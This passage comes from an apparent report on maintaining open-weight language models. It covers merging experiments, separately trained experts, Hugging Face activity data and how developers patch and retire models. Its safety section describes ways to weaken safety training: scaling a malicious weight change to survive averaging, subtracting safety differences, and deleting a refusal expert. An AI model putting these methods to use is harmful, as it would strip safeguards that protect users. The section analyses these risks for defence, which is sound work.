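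*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also supports the case for scale. It compared models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights and found that the larger ones needed fewer specialists to approach the best result merging could give. But returns diminished sharply, with five specialists delivering at least 85% of the available gain and six at least 90%. A project that hoped to absorb work from hundreds of contributors in this way would get little from most of them.

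Cao and colleagues did not find the same benefit from size. They averaged eight specialists built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The average loss was 13.7% at 3 billion weights, 17.4% at 7 billion and 19.0% at 14 billion. Most of that increase comes from one test, WNLI, which asks what a pronoun refers to. At 14 billion weights, accuracy on it fell from 84.5% to 12.7%, far worse than guessing. The other seven tasks lost about 9% on average at every size. Sentiment analysis lost only about 2%, while recognising duplicate questions lost more than 25%. The choice of tasks to merge affected the loss much more than the model's size or the merging method did.

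Yadav and colleagues trained their specialists themselves, on cleanly separated tasks, but outside contributions are messier. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) came closer to the situation a maintainer would face. For each of four Llama and Qwen models, with 3 billion to 8 billion weights, the researchers collected 12 fine-tunes that other people had published for their own purposes. They merged random selections of two to twelve and tested the merged models on 16 standard benchmarks.

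Simply adding the task vectors was the only one of six methods that reliably improved on the base model, and the gain was generally below 1%. TIES, a more elaborate method, discards small changes and then, for each weight, keeps only the changes that agree with the majority direction. Its results stayed close to the base model's. The study is encouraging because it shows that strangers' fine-tunes contain something useful that a merge can recover. But a maintainer would have to evaluate a dozen contributions to get that small gain, and a developer's next checkpoint usually brings a much larger one.

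Better results seem to require coordination among contributors. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that merged models keep their skills most consistently when the original models are similar in size and their tasks are related. *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that adapters trained jointly by several parties also gained most when the parties' tasks were closely related.

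According to *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), plain averaging works best with specialist models trained for less time than would give the best performance on their own. TIES works best with overtrained models, and more so as models get larger. A contributor would therefore need to know which method the maintainer planned to use before deciding when to stop training. Software contributors also follow a project's rules, but how long they work on a patch doesn't determine whether it can be merged.

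Leading developers do merge models. Yadav and colleagues note that Meta used merging to build Llama 3 and Google used it to build Gemma 2. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) reports that Cohere, a Canadian developer, merged specialist models to make Command A. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek instead had specialist models generate examples and trained one model on them. Each developer was combining its own work and controlled the base model, the data and the training of every specialist, so it could arrange the conditions under which merging succeeds. That makes merging useful inside a company, but it does not give outsiders a way to contribute changes.

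### Separately trained parts in FlexOlmo

Another way to avoid conflicts is to give each contributor a separate part of the model. Some language models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a small router selects which of them process each fragment of text. Developers normally train all the experts together, but Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained them separately in *FlexOlmo*.

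In their design, a data owner downloads a public model and adds a new expert beside the original. The owner trains only the new expert and its entry in the router, on private data, while the public model's weights stay fixed. Because every owner trains against the same fixed model, the new experts learn to work with it and, indirectly, with each other. The developer can then combine them without seeing anyone's data. Removing an expert also removes its owner's data from the model, which plain averaging cannot guarantee.

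The team, mostly at Ai2, tested this with a public model of 7 billion weights and seven collections of text that stood in for private data, including news, code and academic papers. The assembled model had 37 billion weights. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier method of combining separately trained models. In a smaller test with four experts, a version without the shared training procedure scored 38.8, compared with 46.7 for the full procedure. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little.

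Contributing an expert takes much more computing than sending a patch. Ai2's public model took 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips three days to train, and each expert then trained on a twentieth as much text. At the same speed, training an expert on a single chip would take about 77 days, and it would actually take longer because two experts run at once. Private data can also leak. When the researchers prompted the assembled model with the openings of documents from the mathematics collection, it reproduced 0.7% of them almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on that collection. The team recommends extra privacy protection for sensitive data.

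FlexOlmo's experts added knowledge during pre-training. The same approach failed when Ai2 researchers applied it to post-training, which changes how a model behaves across all subjects. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) found that contributors also had to change some of the shared weights. The researchers' successor method, BAR, lets contributors change those weights in the later stages of training, then averages their versions of those weights and briefly trains the router. The researchers built experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety on a model with 7 billion weights.

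| Way of adding the four skills | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, nothing added | 31.3 |
| Plain averaging, after long training on each subject | 6.5 |
| Plain averaging, after short training only | 36.9 |
| BAR | 49.1 |
| Retraining on everything together | 50.5 |

BAR performs almost as well as full retraining, and it allows something like a software update. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score by 16.5 points and lowered no other category by more than half a point. Plain averaging after long training produced a model that barely functioned, which suggests that averaging becomes less reliable as contributors put more work into their changes.

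A major limitation of BAR for stewardship is that contributors must retrain every expert if the developer improves the underlying model. A company that maintains a Linux driver also has to adapt it to new kernel versions, but can often do so by editing a few lines. The experts also make the model larger and more expensive to run. *FlexMoRE* (2026) explores whether small, low-rank experts could replace the full-size ones in FlexOlmo's design, which might make experts cheaper to contribute and run. So far, FlexOlmo and BAR are demonstrations by research teams that acted as all the contributors themselves.

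### Effects on safety training

Merging combines the changes from safety training in the same way as any other changes to a model. Morrison and colleagues' safety specialist scored 94.6 on safety benchmarks, while their other specialists scored between 75 and 79. A plain average of separately trained models, without the long subject training, scored 78.5, losing most of the safety specialist's advantage. BAR, which kept the safety expert as a separate part, scored 94.0.

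The low score after averaging shows dilution. None of the contributors set out to make the model unsafe, and nothing suggests that one of them passed harmful behaviour to the rest. But merging has no mechanism to keep harmful changes out. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a contributor may unknowingly bring that weakness into a merge.

In an average of eight models, each contribution has one-eighth of its original strength, but a malicious contributor could cancel the averaging by multiplying their own difference by eight before uploading it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that a real platform would need to exclude malicious or faulty models. They suggest evaluating the shared model regularly and flagging unusually large changes. Flagging would catch this attack, but a modest change that affected only rare requests could pass both checks.

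Weight arithmetic can also repair safety training. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that subtract a base model's weights from those of a safety-trained version and add the difference to a fine-tuned model that has started complying with harmful requests. This takes seconds and needs no further training. Researchers disagree about how cleanly it can work, because safety and capability changes may not be separable in the weights. Hitit and colleagues note that a negative multiplier can make a model forget an unwanted skill. In principle, someone could weaken safety training the same way, since subtracting a difference is as easy as adding one.

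Keeping safety training in a separate expert protects it from dilution but makes it easier to remove. BAR scored 74.9 on the safety benchmarks without its safety expert. The feature that lets data owners withdraw from FlexOlmo would also let anyone who downloads a model built this way delete the expert trained to refuse unsafe requests.

### Contributing data, tests and training recipes

Outsiders can also contribute to the training data, tests and code that specifies a training run, which together produce the weights. People can read, discuss and edit these files, and teams already share many of them. Shi and colleagues trained their mathematics and code experts partly on public collections that other groups had assembled. Hitit and colleagues ran their 16 benchmarks with the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source testing program that came out of community-led model development.

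A few projects have opened the whole process. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) describes the BigScience Workshop, in which more than 1,000 people from 250 organisations helped develop the language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. Marin, a newer, self-described open lab, does its research in public on GitHub from the start. People propose changes through pull requests that the community reviews, as they would for software.

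This restores much of what merging loses. If a contributor proposes a different filter for the training data, reviewers can read the new rule, check which documents it would discard and ask for revisions. Two proposals that edit the same part of a recipe produce an ordinary conflict that people can discuss. Because proposals can interact during training, as they do in a merge, reviewers still can't tell from the text whether the resulting model will be better, so someone has to run the experiment.

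Outsiders therefore depend on whoever controls the computing power, even when they can read and comment on everything. An accepted change to the training recipe also improves only models trained after it, whereas Raffel wanted the community to keep improving a model that people already use.

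## Activity data from model-hosting platforms

Hugging Face gives each model a repository much like one on GitHub. It stores the weights, a description and often some code, and keeps a history of commits. Anyone can use its "Community" tab to start a discussion or propose changes through a pull request. Records of who uses these pages, and for how long, are the best available evidence on whether models attract lasting communities like those that maintain open-source software.

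### How long people discuss a model

Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, collected data on Hugging Face's public models from 25 May 2022 to 10 December 2024, including all comments and pull requests. They found 1,122,334 models from 247,838 authors. Only 94,997 of these models, or 8.5%, had any comments or pull requests.

Among models with some activity, that activity lasted 43 days on average. About two people took part per model, and each made an average of 1.58 comments or pull requests. A few busy models raised these averages, so most models fell below them.

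The researchers tracked how interest develops by counting weekly comments and participants for models with at least 100 days of activity, starting from each model's first comment. Both counts peaked early, fell sharply and settled at a low level after about 50 days. These results describe longer-lived discussions, since the comparison excluded models with shorter records.

The 43-day average is less reliable than that curve. Activity from bots and stray late visitors raises the average, while the many models that were still new when data collection stopped lower it. Users released about 15 times as many models in the last three months of the period as in the first three, and a model published at the start of November 2024 could show at most 40 days of activity.

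In open-source software, popular projects generally last longer. Choksi and colleagues tested whether this holds for models by calculating Kendall's tau, a measure of trend, for each model with at least ten participants. It compares every pair of weeks:

τ = (pairs where the later week was busier − pairs where it was quieter) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means that activity rose every week, and −1 means that it fell every week. Models with more than 100 participants consistently had a τ below −0.3. If no two weeks tie, a τ of −0.3 means that the later week was quieter in 65% of pairs of weeks.

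The models most likely to keep a community also lost most of their participants, so the low averages don't merely reflect uploads that nobody uses. But this result doesn't show that size drives people away, because it is partly due to how models get large communities. A famous model attracts many participants in its launch week, which leaves room for a large decline, while a model with ten participants has so few comments that a trend is hard to detect.

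The data are two years old, and Hugging Face now hosts more than 3 million models. Hugging Face (2026) repeated the six-week figure in a March report, but took it from Choksi and colleagues, so it is not a second measurement. One recent model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, fits the pattern. It was released in August 2026 and collected nearly 19,000 likes in just under three months, and 凤凰网 reports that more than 13,000 of them came in the first month. But likes record approval, and people can keep discussing a model after it stops receiving likes.

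### Communities that move from model to model

Activity on individual models fell to low levels, but activity across Hugging Face as a whole grew. Users wrote nearly nine times as many comments in the last three months of the study as in the first three.

Choksi and colleagues followed models tagged "MLX", the name of Apple's software for running machine learning on its own chips, to find out where people went. People who use these models share the same hardware and tools. Each new model brought a burst of comments, many from users who had tried to run it and hit technical problems. Most models then received no more comments, and the next burst came on a newer model. The researchers saw similar movement among models tagged for image generation, art, finance and role-playing, and call such communities nomadic. Even in busy periods, a few people wrote most of the comments.

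Software users stay with what they use partly because switching takes a lot of work. Moving a website to a new programming framework, for example, can take developers longer than they spent using the old one. When a software community leaves all at once, the usual cause is a dispute. Many of OpenOffice's developers left to work on their own copy, LibreOffice, in what programmers call a hostile fork. Choksi and colleagues write that the software equivalent of the pattern on Hugging Face "would be a hostile fork occurring every 50 days".

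The comparison conveys the speed of the movement but is misleading in other ways. LibreOffice's developers objected to how OpenOffice was run, and they took its code with them, so years of earlier work continued in the new project. People who move to a newer model usually have no objection to the old one's developer. They can take their data, scripts and experience with them, but not the changes they made to the old weights, so they preserve less of the earlier work than LibreOffice's developers did.

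It also weakens forking as a check on whoever runs a project. Choksi and colleagues argue that dissenters would need time to organise around a fork of a model, and by then most users would have moved on. Users can still switch to a competitor's model, which puts competitive pressure on developers but gives nobody a say in how the old model develops.

### The discussions that lasted

Some models did hold people's attention. To find them, the researchers counted the distinct participants each week and added up the weekly counts. A model with ten people commenting every week for ten weeks would score 100, while one with fifty people commenting in only a single week would score 50. The researchers then read every comment on the highest-scoring models and described four of those models in detail.

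| Model | Who runs it | What is open | What people mainly discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, a language model | Meta | Weights, with restrictions on use | How to get access |
| Whisper-large-v2, for speech recognition | OpenAI | Weights, for any use | Technical support and commercial use |
| OrangeMix, for anime images | An individual | The training process, with restrictions on use | Prompts, techniques and commercial use |
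| Geneformer, for gene-expression data | An individual representing a research consortium | The training process and any use | Technical questions, requests for data and proposed changes |

People in long discussions were usually not developing the model together. On Llama 3's page, a thread about rejected access requests drew 53 replies. One Hugging Face employee wrote 29% of the comments on Whisper, mostly to answer support questions. Choksi and colleagues conclude that models have communities of users, who ask for documentation, access and help, whereas software has communities of developers.

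Geneformer was the exception. Biologists use it to analyse which genes are active in individual cells. Outsiders' pull requests included substantive technical work, and the maintainer replied to their requests for data and for help reproducing results. One user pointed out that the consortium had published the training data only in processed form, and asked for the original data, which is not needed to run the model, in order to try other model designs.

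Among the models with the longest-running discussions on Hugging Face, only Geneformer was open in both its training process and its use. That openness may help explain why its discussions lasted, but it probably isn't enough on its own, because OLMo is also open in both respects and isn't in that group. Geneformer's users were also researchers in one field, with professional reasons to check and extend the model. They had an attentive maintainer, and a new general-purpose chatbot would not have replaced such a specialised model. A single case can't show which of these conditions mattered most.

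The contributions to Geneformer also may not have changed its weights, since a model's repository can hold code too. Geneformer shows that outsiders will do technical work around a model under the right conditions, but it is weaker evidence that they can improve the model itself.

### What people change in model repositories

On most models, outsiders' commits and pull requests concern documentation. Choksi and colleagues found this in their own data and note that two studies from 2024 found the same, *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* by Castaño and colleagues and another by Osborne, Ding and Kirk. People outside the development team can clarify a description or correct a configuration file, but they have little chance to contribute to a model that its developer treats as finished. The developer has little reason to resume work on it if the same computing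 power could go into a better one.

Much of the technical work takes place on GitHub rather than Hugging Face. In *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) compared the two platforms for 904 language models in 325 families, where a family is all the models whose code is in the same GitHub repository. On GitHub, contributors typically specified model versions, improved the quality and speed of the training code, and updated the other software it relied on. On Hugging Face, they mostly set up repositories, improved descriptions, and adjusted how the model handled data and how users ran it. Changes on the two platforms were more similar in families where the same people worked on both.

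Work often continued on GitHub while the matching Hugging Face repository was inactive, or the reverse. The researchers identified eight timing patterns. In the most common (39.4%), activity on the two platforms overlapped little and came with long delays. Changes on Hugging Face followed changes on GitHub by about 16 days on average.

The developer of an Indonesian language model, for example, created its Hugging Face repository in June 2020 and then did not change it until late September. During July and August, contributors on GitHub updated the model's description, corrected names, changed the base model in the code and added a training script. Only a few of these updates appeared on Hugging Face when work there resumed, so people who downloaded the model still got some outdated or incomplete information.

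The 16-day figure is based only on the timing of commits. Ajibode and colleagues did not trace whether a particular change on GitHub reached Hugging Face, so a later commit on Hugging Face may be unrelated to the earlier one on GitHub. They therefore treat their results as a lower bound on how poorly the two platforms are coordinated.

GitHub has been compared to an original software project and Hugging Face to a Linux distribution. But a fix to a training script reaches users only if someone trains the model again, an expensive step that the comparison leaves out.

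Some of the mismatch, however, is ordinary neglect, which software practices could reduce. Ajibode and colleagues recommend prompting contributors to check whether a change affects the other platform, and recording which version of the code produced each set of weights. Both take little effort for a model of any size. They also suggest that a change to the training code could automatically trigger a rebuild of the model. That is feasible for a small model, but for a leading one, a minor edit could trigger weeks of training.

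### Counting derivatives

Few people work together on a published model, but many build their own versions of it. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models in its August 2026 report, according to the analyst firm Constellation Research. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of the year. By the end of November, Qwen had more than 170,000.

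The number of Qwen derivatives depends on who counts them and how. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba claimed over 300,000 in August, according to Fortune (2026), about twice as many as Hugging Face counted that month.

These totals don't measure how much work went into the derivatives. A derivative may be a careful fine-tune for medical Czech or just the original model in a different file format. Software also creates some of them. In September 2026, software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网.

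*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), an April study of about 1,500 leading open language models, counts derivatives more strictly. It includes only those that name one of these models as their base and have more than five downloads. It also excludes copies that were only converted to GGUF or MLX, two formats for running models on personal computers. Qwen still accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024.

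Reformatted copies therefore don't fully explain Qwen's lead. Lambert and Brand attribute an odd jump in June 2024 mostly to spam that the filter missed. They report shares, not totals, so their study doesn't show how many of the 170,000 derivatives involved further training.

Their figures suggest that people who build on models also move from model to model, though more slowly than people who comment. The French company Mistral's share of new derivatives peaked at 57% in December 2023. Meta's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Qwen has had a share of at least 40% since May 2025, through several releases, so a family of models can keep its position much longer than a single model keeps its audience.

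### Downloads and outside converters

Downloads are heavily concentrated in a small share of models. In March 2026, the 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, according to Hugging Face. By August, 1.5% of the 2.96 million model repositories, or about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of downloads, according to a Hugging Face report cited in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

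The share of models with almost no users is less certain. The March report put about half of all models below 200 downloads, while the August report put it at 85.6%. New uploads can't explain the difference. Hugging Face had 2.43 million models at the start of the year. If half of those and every model added by the end of July had fewer than 200 downloads, the share would have reached only about 59%. Hugging Face probably changed its method, so the two figures don't show a trend.

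Either figure makes it less striking that only 8.5% of models have any discussion. Many of the models without discussion probably have hardly any users, and GitHub also hosts plenty of abandoned code. Choksi and colleagues relied on earlier research to describe open-source software and did not measure a matched set of GitHub projects. Their finding about large communities is more informative than the 8.5%, because it concerns models that people clearly cared about.

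Downloads measure use only roughly. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a model adds to the total each time it runs. Repeat downloads by the same user also count, as AI World points out, but a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of customers counts only once. Small models gain most from automated use. theCUBE Research reports that, among models that state their size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date.

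Even so, downloads show that use can last much longer than discussion. Lambert and Brand compare a model's total downloads at a given age with those of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age:

relative adoption = the model's downloads / the tenth-ranked model's downloads

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19 after a week and 20 after 180 days. It must have kept attracting downloads for months to hold its lead as the benchmark rose. If someone finds a serious fault in such a model, its users will need a fix long after most of the people who discussed it at launch have left.

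Many users get a model from someone other than its developer. The third-largest source of derivatives, after Alibaba and Google, is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-fine-tune versions of other developers' models. Compression usually means quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a good home graphics card. Other developers build on Unsloth's versions, so a derivative may be two or more steps away from the original.

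*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) assembled Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Drawing on that research, Hugging Face reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while companies' share fell from about 70% to 37%. The company says that individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and redistribute models now influence what ordinary users can run.

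Companies also adapt existing models. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the American open models with over 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese models. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new repositories, many of them optimised for their own chips. Chip makers also worked on PyTorch to make it run well on their hardware, but those improvements went into code that everyone shared.

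Converters do much the same job as Linux distributors, and distribution is one of the parts of stewardship that carry over best to weights. Conversion is largely mechanical, so if Alibaba corrected a Qwen checkpoint, Unsloth could convert the new one with little work, whereas a fine-tune would have to be retrained. But each extra step adds a party that must act before a fix reaches users, and people who upload converted models usually haven't committed to passing fixes along, as Debian's maintainers have.

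### Contributors on other platforms and across model families

People may be working on a model even when its Hugging Face page shows little activity. EleutherAI has a strong community of contributors, but they mostly talk on the chat service Discord and use Hugging Face to store weights. Many people who run models at home meet on Reddit's LocalLlama forum. Choksi and colleagues acknowledge these groups and recommend that future studies follow communities across platforms.

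Users can share advice, tests and fine-tuning recipes on Discord without leaving any trace on a model's page, so how soon comments there stop may greatly understate the community's activity. Improvements to the weights are harder to miss, because somebody has to publish new files before others can use them. The scarcity of technical pull requests is therefore better evidence that outsiders seldom improve the original model. However, pull requests wouldn't show whether a developer took suggestions in private and used them in the next release.

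Counting each model separately can also hide continuity. The Qwen3 family alone has 66 models, each with its own page, and a user who reports a fault in one may see it fixed in a later one. Similarly, Python's community would look short-lived if we measured it by the comments on a single version.

But Python's versions share code that outsiders helped write, and many of its contributors work on one version after another. Alibaba's staff decide what passes from one Qwen model to the next, and a product line can continue for years without outsiders taking part. Tags and comment counts can't show whether outsiders help shape a model line. To find out, researchers would have to follow individual participants from release to release and check whether their reports changed the later models.

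Among the groups that Choksi and colleagues studied, the MLX users had the clearest continuity. They kept reappearing as models came and went, and they all used Apple's software, which programmers can revise from one version to the next.

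## What developers update after releasing a model

A published model is a folder of files, and the weights are only some of them. In the repository for *gpt-oss-120b*, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, 15 large files hold the main copy of the weights. Smaller files hold the licence, a description, the configuration, the chat template and the tokenizer. The last two prepare text for the model. The chat template joins a conversation into one string, with markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, and the tokenizer splits text into numbered fragments.

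A model learns from conversations in one exact format. If the chat template uses a different format, the model can perform badly even though nothing is wrong with its weights.

After a release, a developer can correct the files that accompany the weights, publish a new checkpoint under a similar name, or drop the model in favour of a successor. Model cards, repositories and changelogs for four model families contain examples of all three.

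| Date | Model | What the developer did | New weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | Kimi K2 | Fixed the chat template and tokenizer | No |
| July–August 2025 | Qwen3 | Published new checkpoints in three sizes | Yes |
| From August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Revised the licence file, description and template files | No |
| September 2025 | Kimi K2 | Published K2-Instruct-0905 | Yes |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Published V3.1-Terminus | Yes |
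| November 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Corrected the example code for running the model | No |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Corrected the template and removed the default instructions | No |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Repeated the post-training | Yes |
| August 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Retired the hosted version | No |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Retired the hosted version | No |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Published V4.1-Flash-1017 | Yes |

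Nvidia argues that a model nobody can reproduce is "just a licensed black box", and its open-source page lists weights, data, training recipes and evaluations for Nemotron 3. The page gives no history of changes, so updates to Nemotron are harder to date.

### Corrections to the files around the weights

Moonshot AI had to correct Kimi K2 within days of its release. The first checkpoint, K2-Instruct-0711, is named for 11 July 2025. The first entry in the model card's changelog, which the hosting company FriendliAI (2025) reproduces, is for a fix to the chat template on 15 July. A fault in the template had broken conversations in which the model used tools over several turns, writing requests, such as a flight lookup, for the surrounding program to carry out. Three days later Moonshot revised the template again and changed the default system prompt, the standing instructions placed before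 a conversation. On 11 August it moved the template to a separate file to make it easier to read.

An outside contributor had found what looks like the same fault. In the Hugging Face discussion *Update tokenizer_config.json*, the contributor explained that the old template left out all the model's earlier tool requests, and reported that a corrected template raised Kimi K2's score on a simulated airline help desk from 14% to 50%. This is one person's result on one test, but the gain is much larger than the merging experiments obtained from strangers' fine-tunes. The repair was ordinary open-source work, because the contributor could read the faulty file, change it and test the result.

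The next generation had similar early problems. According to the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company removed a default system prompt that could confuse users and corrected a misnamed marker in the template on 29 January 2026.

The code that runs a model can also contain faults. DeepSeek published an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, on 29 September 2025 with an example program for running it. Two parts of the model needed the numbers that encode each word's position in a text to be arranged differently, and the program mixed up the two arrangements. DeepSeek corrected the program seven weeks later and warned that the mistake might have made the model perform worse. The weights were correct, but anyone who had copied the example into other software had to make the same correction there.

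In about the first two months after releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI left every weight file in the model's repository as originally uploaded. During that time, it revised the licence file and description and accepted a Hugging Face employee's proposal to remove an old template file. An outside contributor, Gallouédec, also had a change merged into the smaller gpt-oss model's repository (*Update chat_template.jinja*).

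Users kept finding problems with the template. *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user's post on Hugging Face, lists differences between the template and OpenAI's published format. *Fix TypeError when an assistant tool call has content*, from another user on the site, proposes a repair for a crash. A third party now maintains a separate template there, *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template*, which combines its own repairs with those from Unsloth and another group. This is a working fork of one component, and its maintainer did not need OpenAI's training data or a cluster of chips to make it.

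Another gpt-oss discussion on Hugging Face shows a limit of such repairs. Users wanted the model to request several tools at once. One guessed that the model had never learned to stop after such requests and instead continued with invented text. A workaround in the surrounding software prevented this, but also kept the model from making more than one request. The user asked an OpenAI employee to confirm this explanation. If the guess is right, the software can fix one fault only by causing the other, and removing both would take more training.

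Some developers no longer supply a standard chat template. DeepSeek released V4-Flash-0731 with Python scripts that format conversations, along with test cases that make formatting errors easier to catch. Kimi K3 also came with a script, and an outsider offered a matching template on Hugging Face in *Add chat_template.jinja, byte-exact with apply_chat_template (transformers + llama.cpp)*. Many programs expect a template, so their maintainers must translate the script and keep the translation up to date.

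A program that loads a model from Hugging Face by name will normally fetch the corrected files, but a company that keeps its own copy has to notice the correction and download it.

### New checkpoints under similar names

Alibaba released Qwen3 on 29 April 2025 in eight sizes. Users could set each model to reason at length before answering (called "thinking") or to answer at once. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published the first updated checkpoint on 21 July as Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, where 2507 stands for July 2025.

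The update removed the switch between thinking and direct answers. According to ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning*, Alibaba had decided after discussions with users to train a separate model for each. A thinking version of the same size followed on 25 July. Anyone who relied on switching had to run two models or stay with the April checkpoint and miss the improvements.

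Alibaba updated only three of the eight model sizes. On 6 August it announced the smallest of the three, with 4 billion weights, as the "final open release" of the July series. Users of the versions with 8, 14 or 32 billion weights got no update in this series. A software maintainer can usually fix a program once for computers of every size, but Alibaba had to train each model size separately.

Developers may also release a new checkpoint in response to bug reports. After DeepSeek released V3.1 on 21 August 2025, users complained that it mixed Chinese with English and sometimes produced stray characters. DeepSeek released V3.1-Terminus 32 days later. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the update reduced both problems and kept the model's original capabilities. This is the clearest case in these records of a company repairing weights in response to users. However, DeepSeek claimed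 only that the faults occurred less often, whereas a programmer who finds the cause of a software bug can usually remove it.

Other new checkpoints are upgrades. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek replaced the preview of V4-Flash with V4-Flash-0731, keeping the same design and size; it "only re-post-trained" the model. Repeating post-training costs much less than training a new model from scratch, so developers can afford to keep improving a model this way. The gains can still be large. V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek published on 10 September 2026, scored 31.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work on a computer's command line. A second checkpoint, V4.1-Flash-1017, published on 17 October, scored 42.3.

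The second checkpoint was easy to install because an operator only had to put the new name in the same command. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, says that "only the weights change", while the design, configuration, tokenizer and message format stay the same. The guide recommends the new checkpoint and keeps the old one available for people who need to reproduce earlier results. Its hardware checks and speed measurements had not been repeated on the new weights. Relying on the earlier results is reasonable for memory use, which depends on the model's size, but they don't show how the model's answers changed.

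These examples show that developers do revise the weights of released models, sometimes within weeks, despite complaints that they never do. But developers alone decide which model sizes to revise and when, and a user cannot take one improvement from a new checkpoint without taking every other change.

### Retirement and replacement

Software projects normally announce a date when support for a version will end. Developers of open-weight models announce such dates mainly for the versions they host themselves. DeepSeek (2026) retired its hosted V4-Flash on 10 September 2026, 41 days after the model's official release and the same day V4.1-Flash came out. For a time, requests for the old model went to the new one, so customers' programs kept running but received answers from a model with a different design.

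The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reported that DeepSeek also planned to replace the larger V4-Pro four days later. DeepSeek then kept V4-Pro running, citing demand from users. Customers had some influence because DeepSeek was still selling them a service, but it had less reason to listen to people who had only downloaded the weights.

Moonshot retired its hosted Kimi K2.5 on 31 August 2026, about seven months after the model came out. In Kimi's *Platform Changelog* (2026), the company told customers to move to Kimi K3, and requests for the old model now return an error.

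People who have downloaded a model's weights keep them after the developer retires the hosted version. A company that depends on K2.5 can therefore keep running it or pay another firm to host it, and can avoid unwanted changes. This is an important advantage of open weights, but the company may be waiting for repairs that nobody intends to make. Alibaba's announcement of a final release is unusual, since most developers move on to the next model and leave the old repository online.

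### Delays in publishing weights

Outsiders may also get the weights late in a model's life. DeepSeek began offering V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, an experimental model that could read images, through its paid service on 21 August 2026. It published the weights on 31 August, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, and retired the hosted version on 10 September. Outsiders could inspect the weights only after half of the model's 20 days on DeepSeek's own service had passed, when people had already started to rely on it. The *Artifacts Hub* counted about 252,000 downloads within weeks.

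A ten-day delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights is short by American standards. RedMonk reports that Meta once published weights on the day it announced a model, but took 96 days for Llama 3.1 and never published the weights of Behemoth, a later and larger model. In August 2026, Meta announced Muse Glimmer with weights "coming soon", then announced a newer version before publishing Muse Glimmer's weights.

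RedMonk's analyst thinks developers used to delay releasing weights mostly for safety reviews, but now do so more often for commercial reasons. A short delay can still help users, because the developer can find faults while it controls every running copy, and the makers of programs such as vLLM can prepare. But outsiders can't examine the weights or repair the template until the weights are released, and a longer delay leaves them less time to do so before the model is replaced. Developers can also avoid the delay, as DeepSeek did when it published V4.1-Flash's weights on the day it launched the model.

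### Version names and changes in behaviour

Many software projects use semantic versioning, in which a version number has three parts, such as 2.4.1. Maintainers raise the first part when users may have to change their own programs, the second when they add a feature that is compatible with the old ones, and the third when they fix a bug without breaking anything that worked before. Through the version number, maintainers make a promise about a documented interface, meaning the commands and data formats that other programs rely on. They sometimes break the promise by mistake, but users still know what was promised.

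A typical model name combines the family, generation, size, type and sometimes a date. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, for example, is a third-generation Qwen model from July 2025 that follows instructions and has 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. The name doesn't show that the model no longer has the switch for turning thinking on and off. Under semantic versioning, removing such a feature would have required a new first number.

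*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode et al., 2024) studied the names of 52,227 models and found 148 naming practices. About 41% of the changes to weight files appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation. Some developers distinguished major from minor releases, but the study found no significant difference between the two in what had changed.

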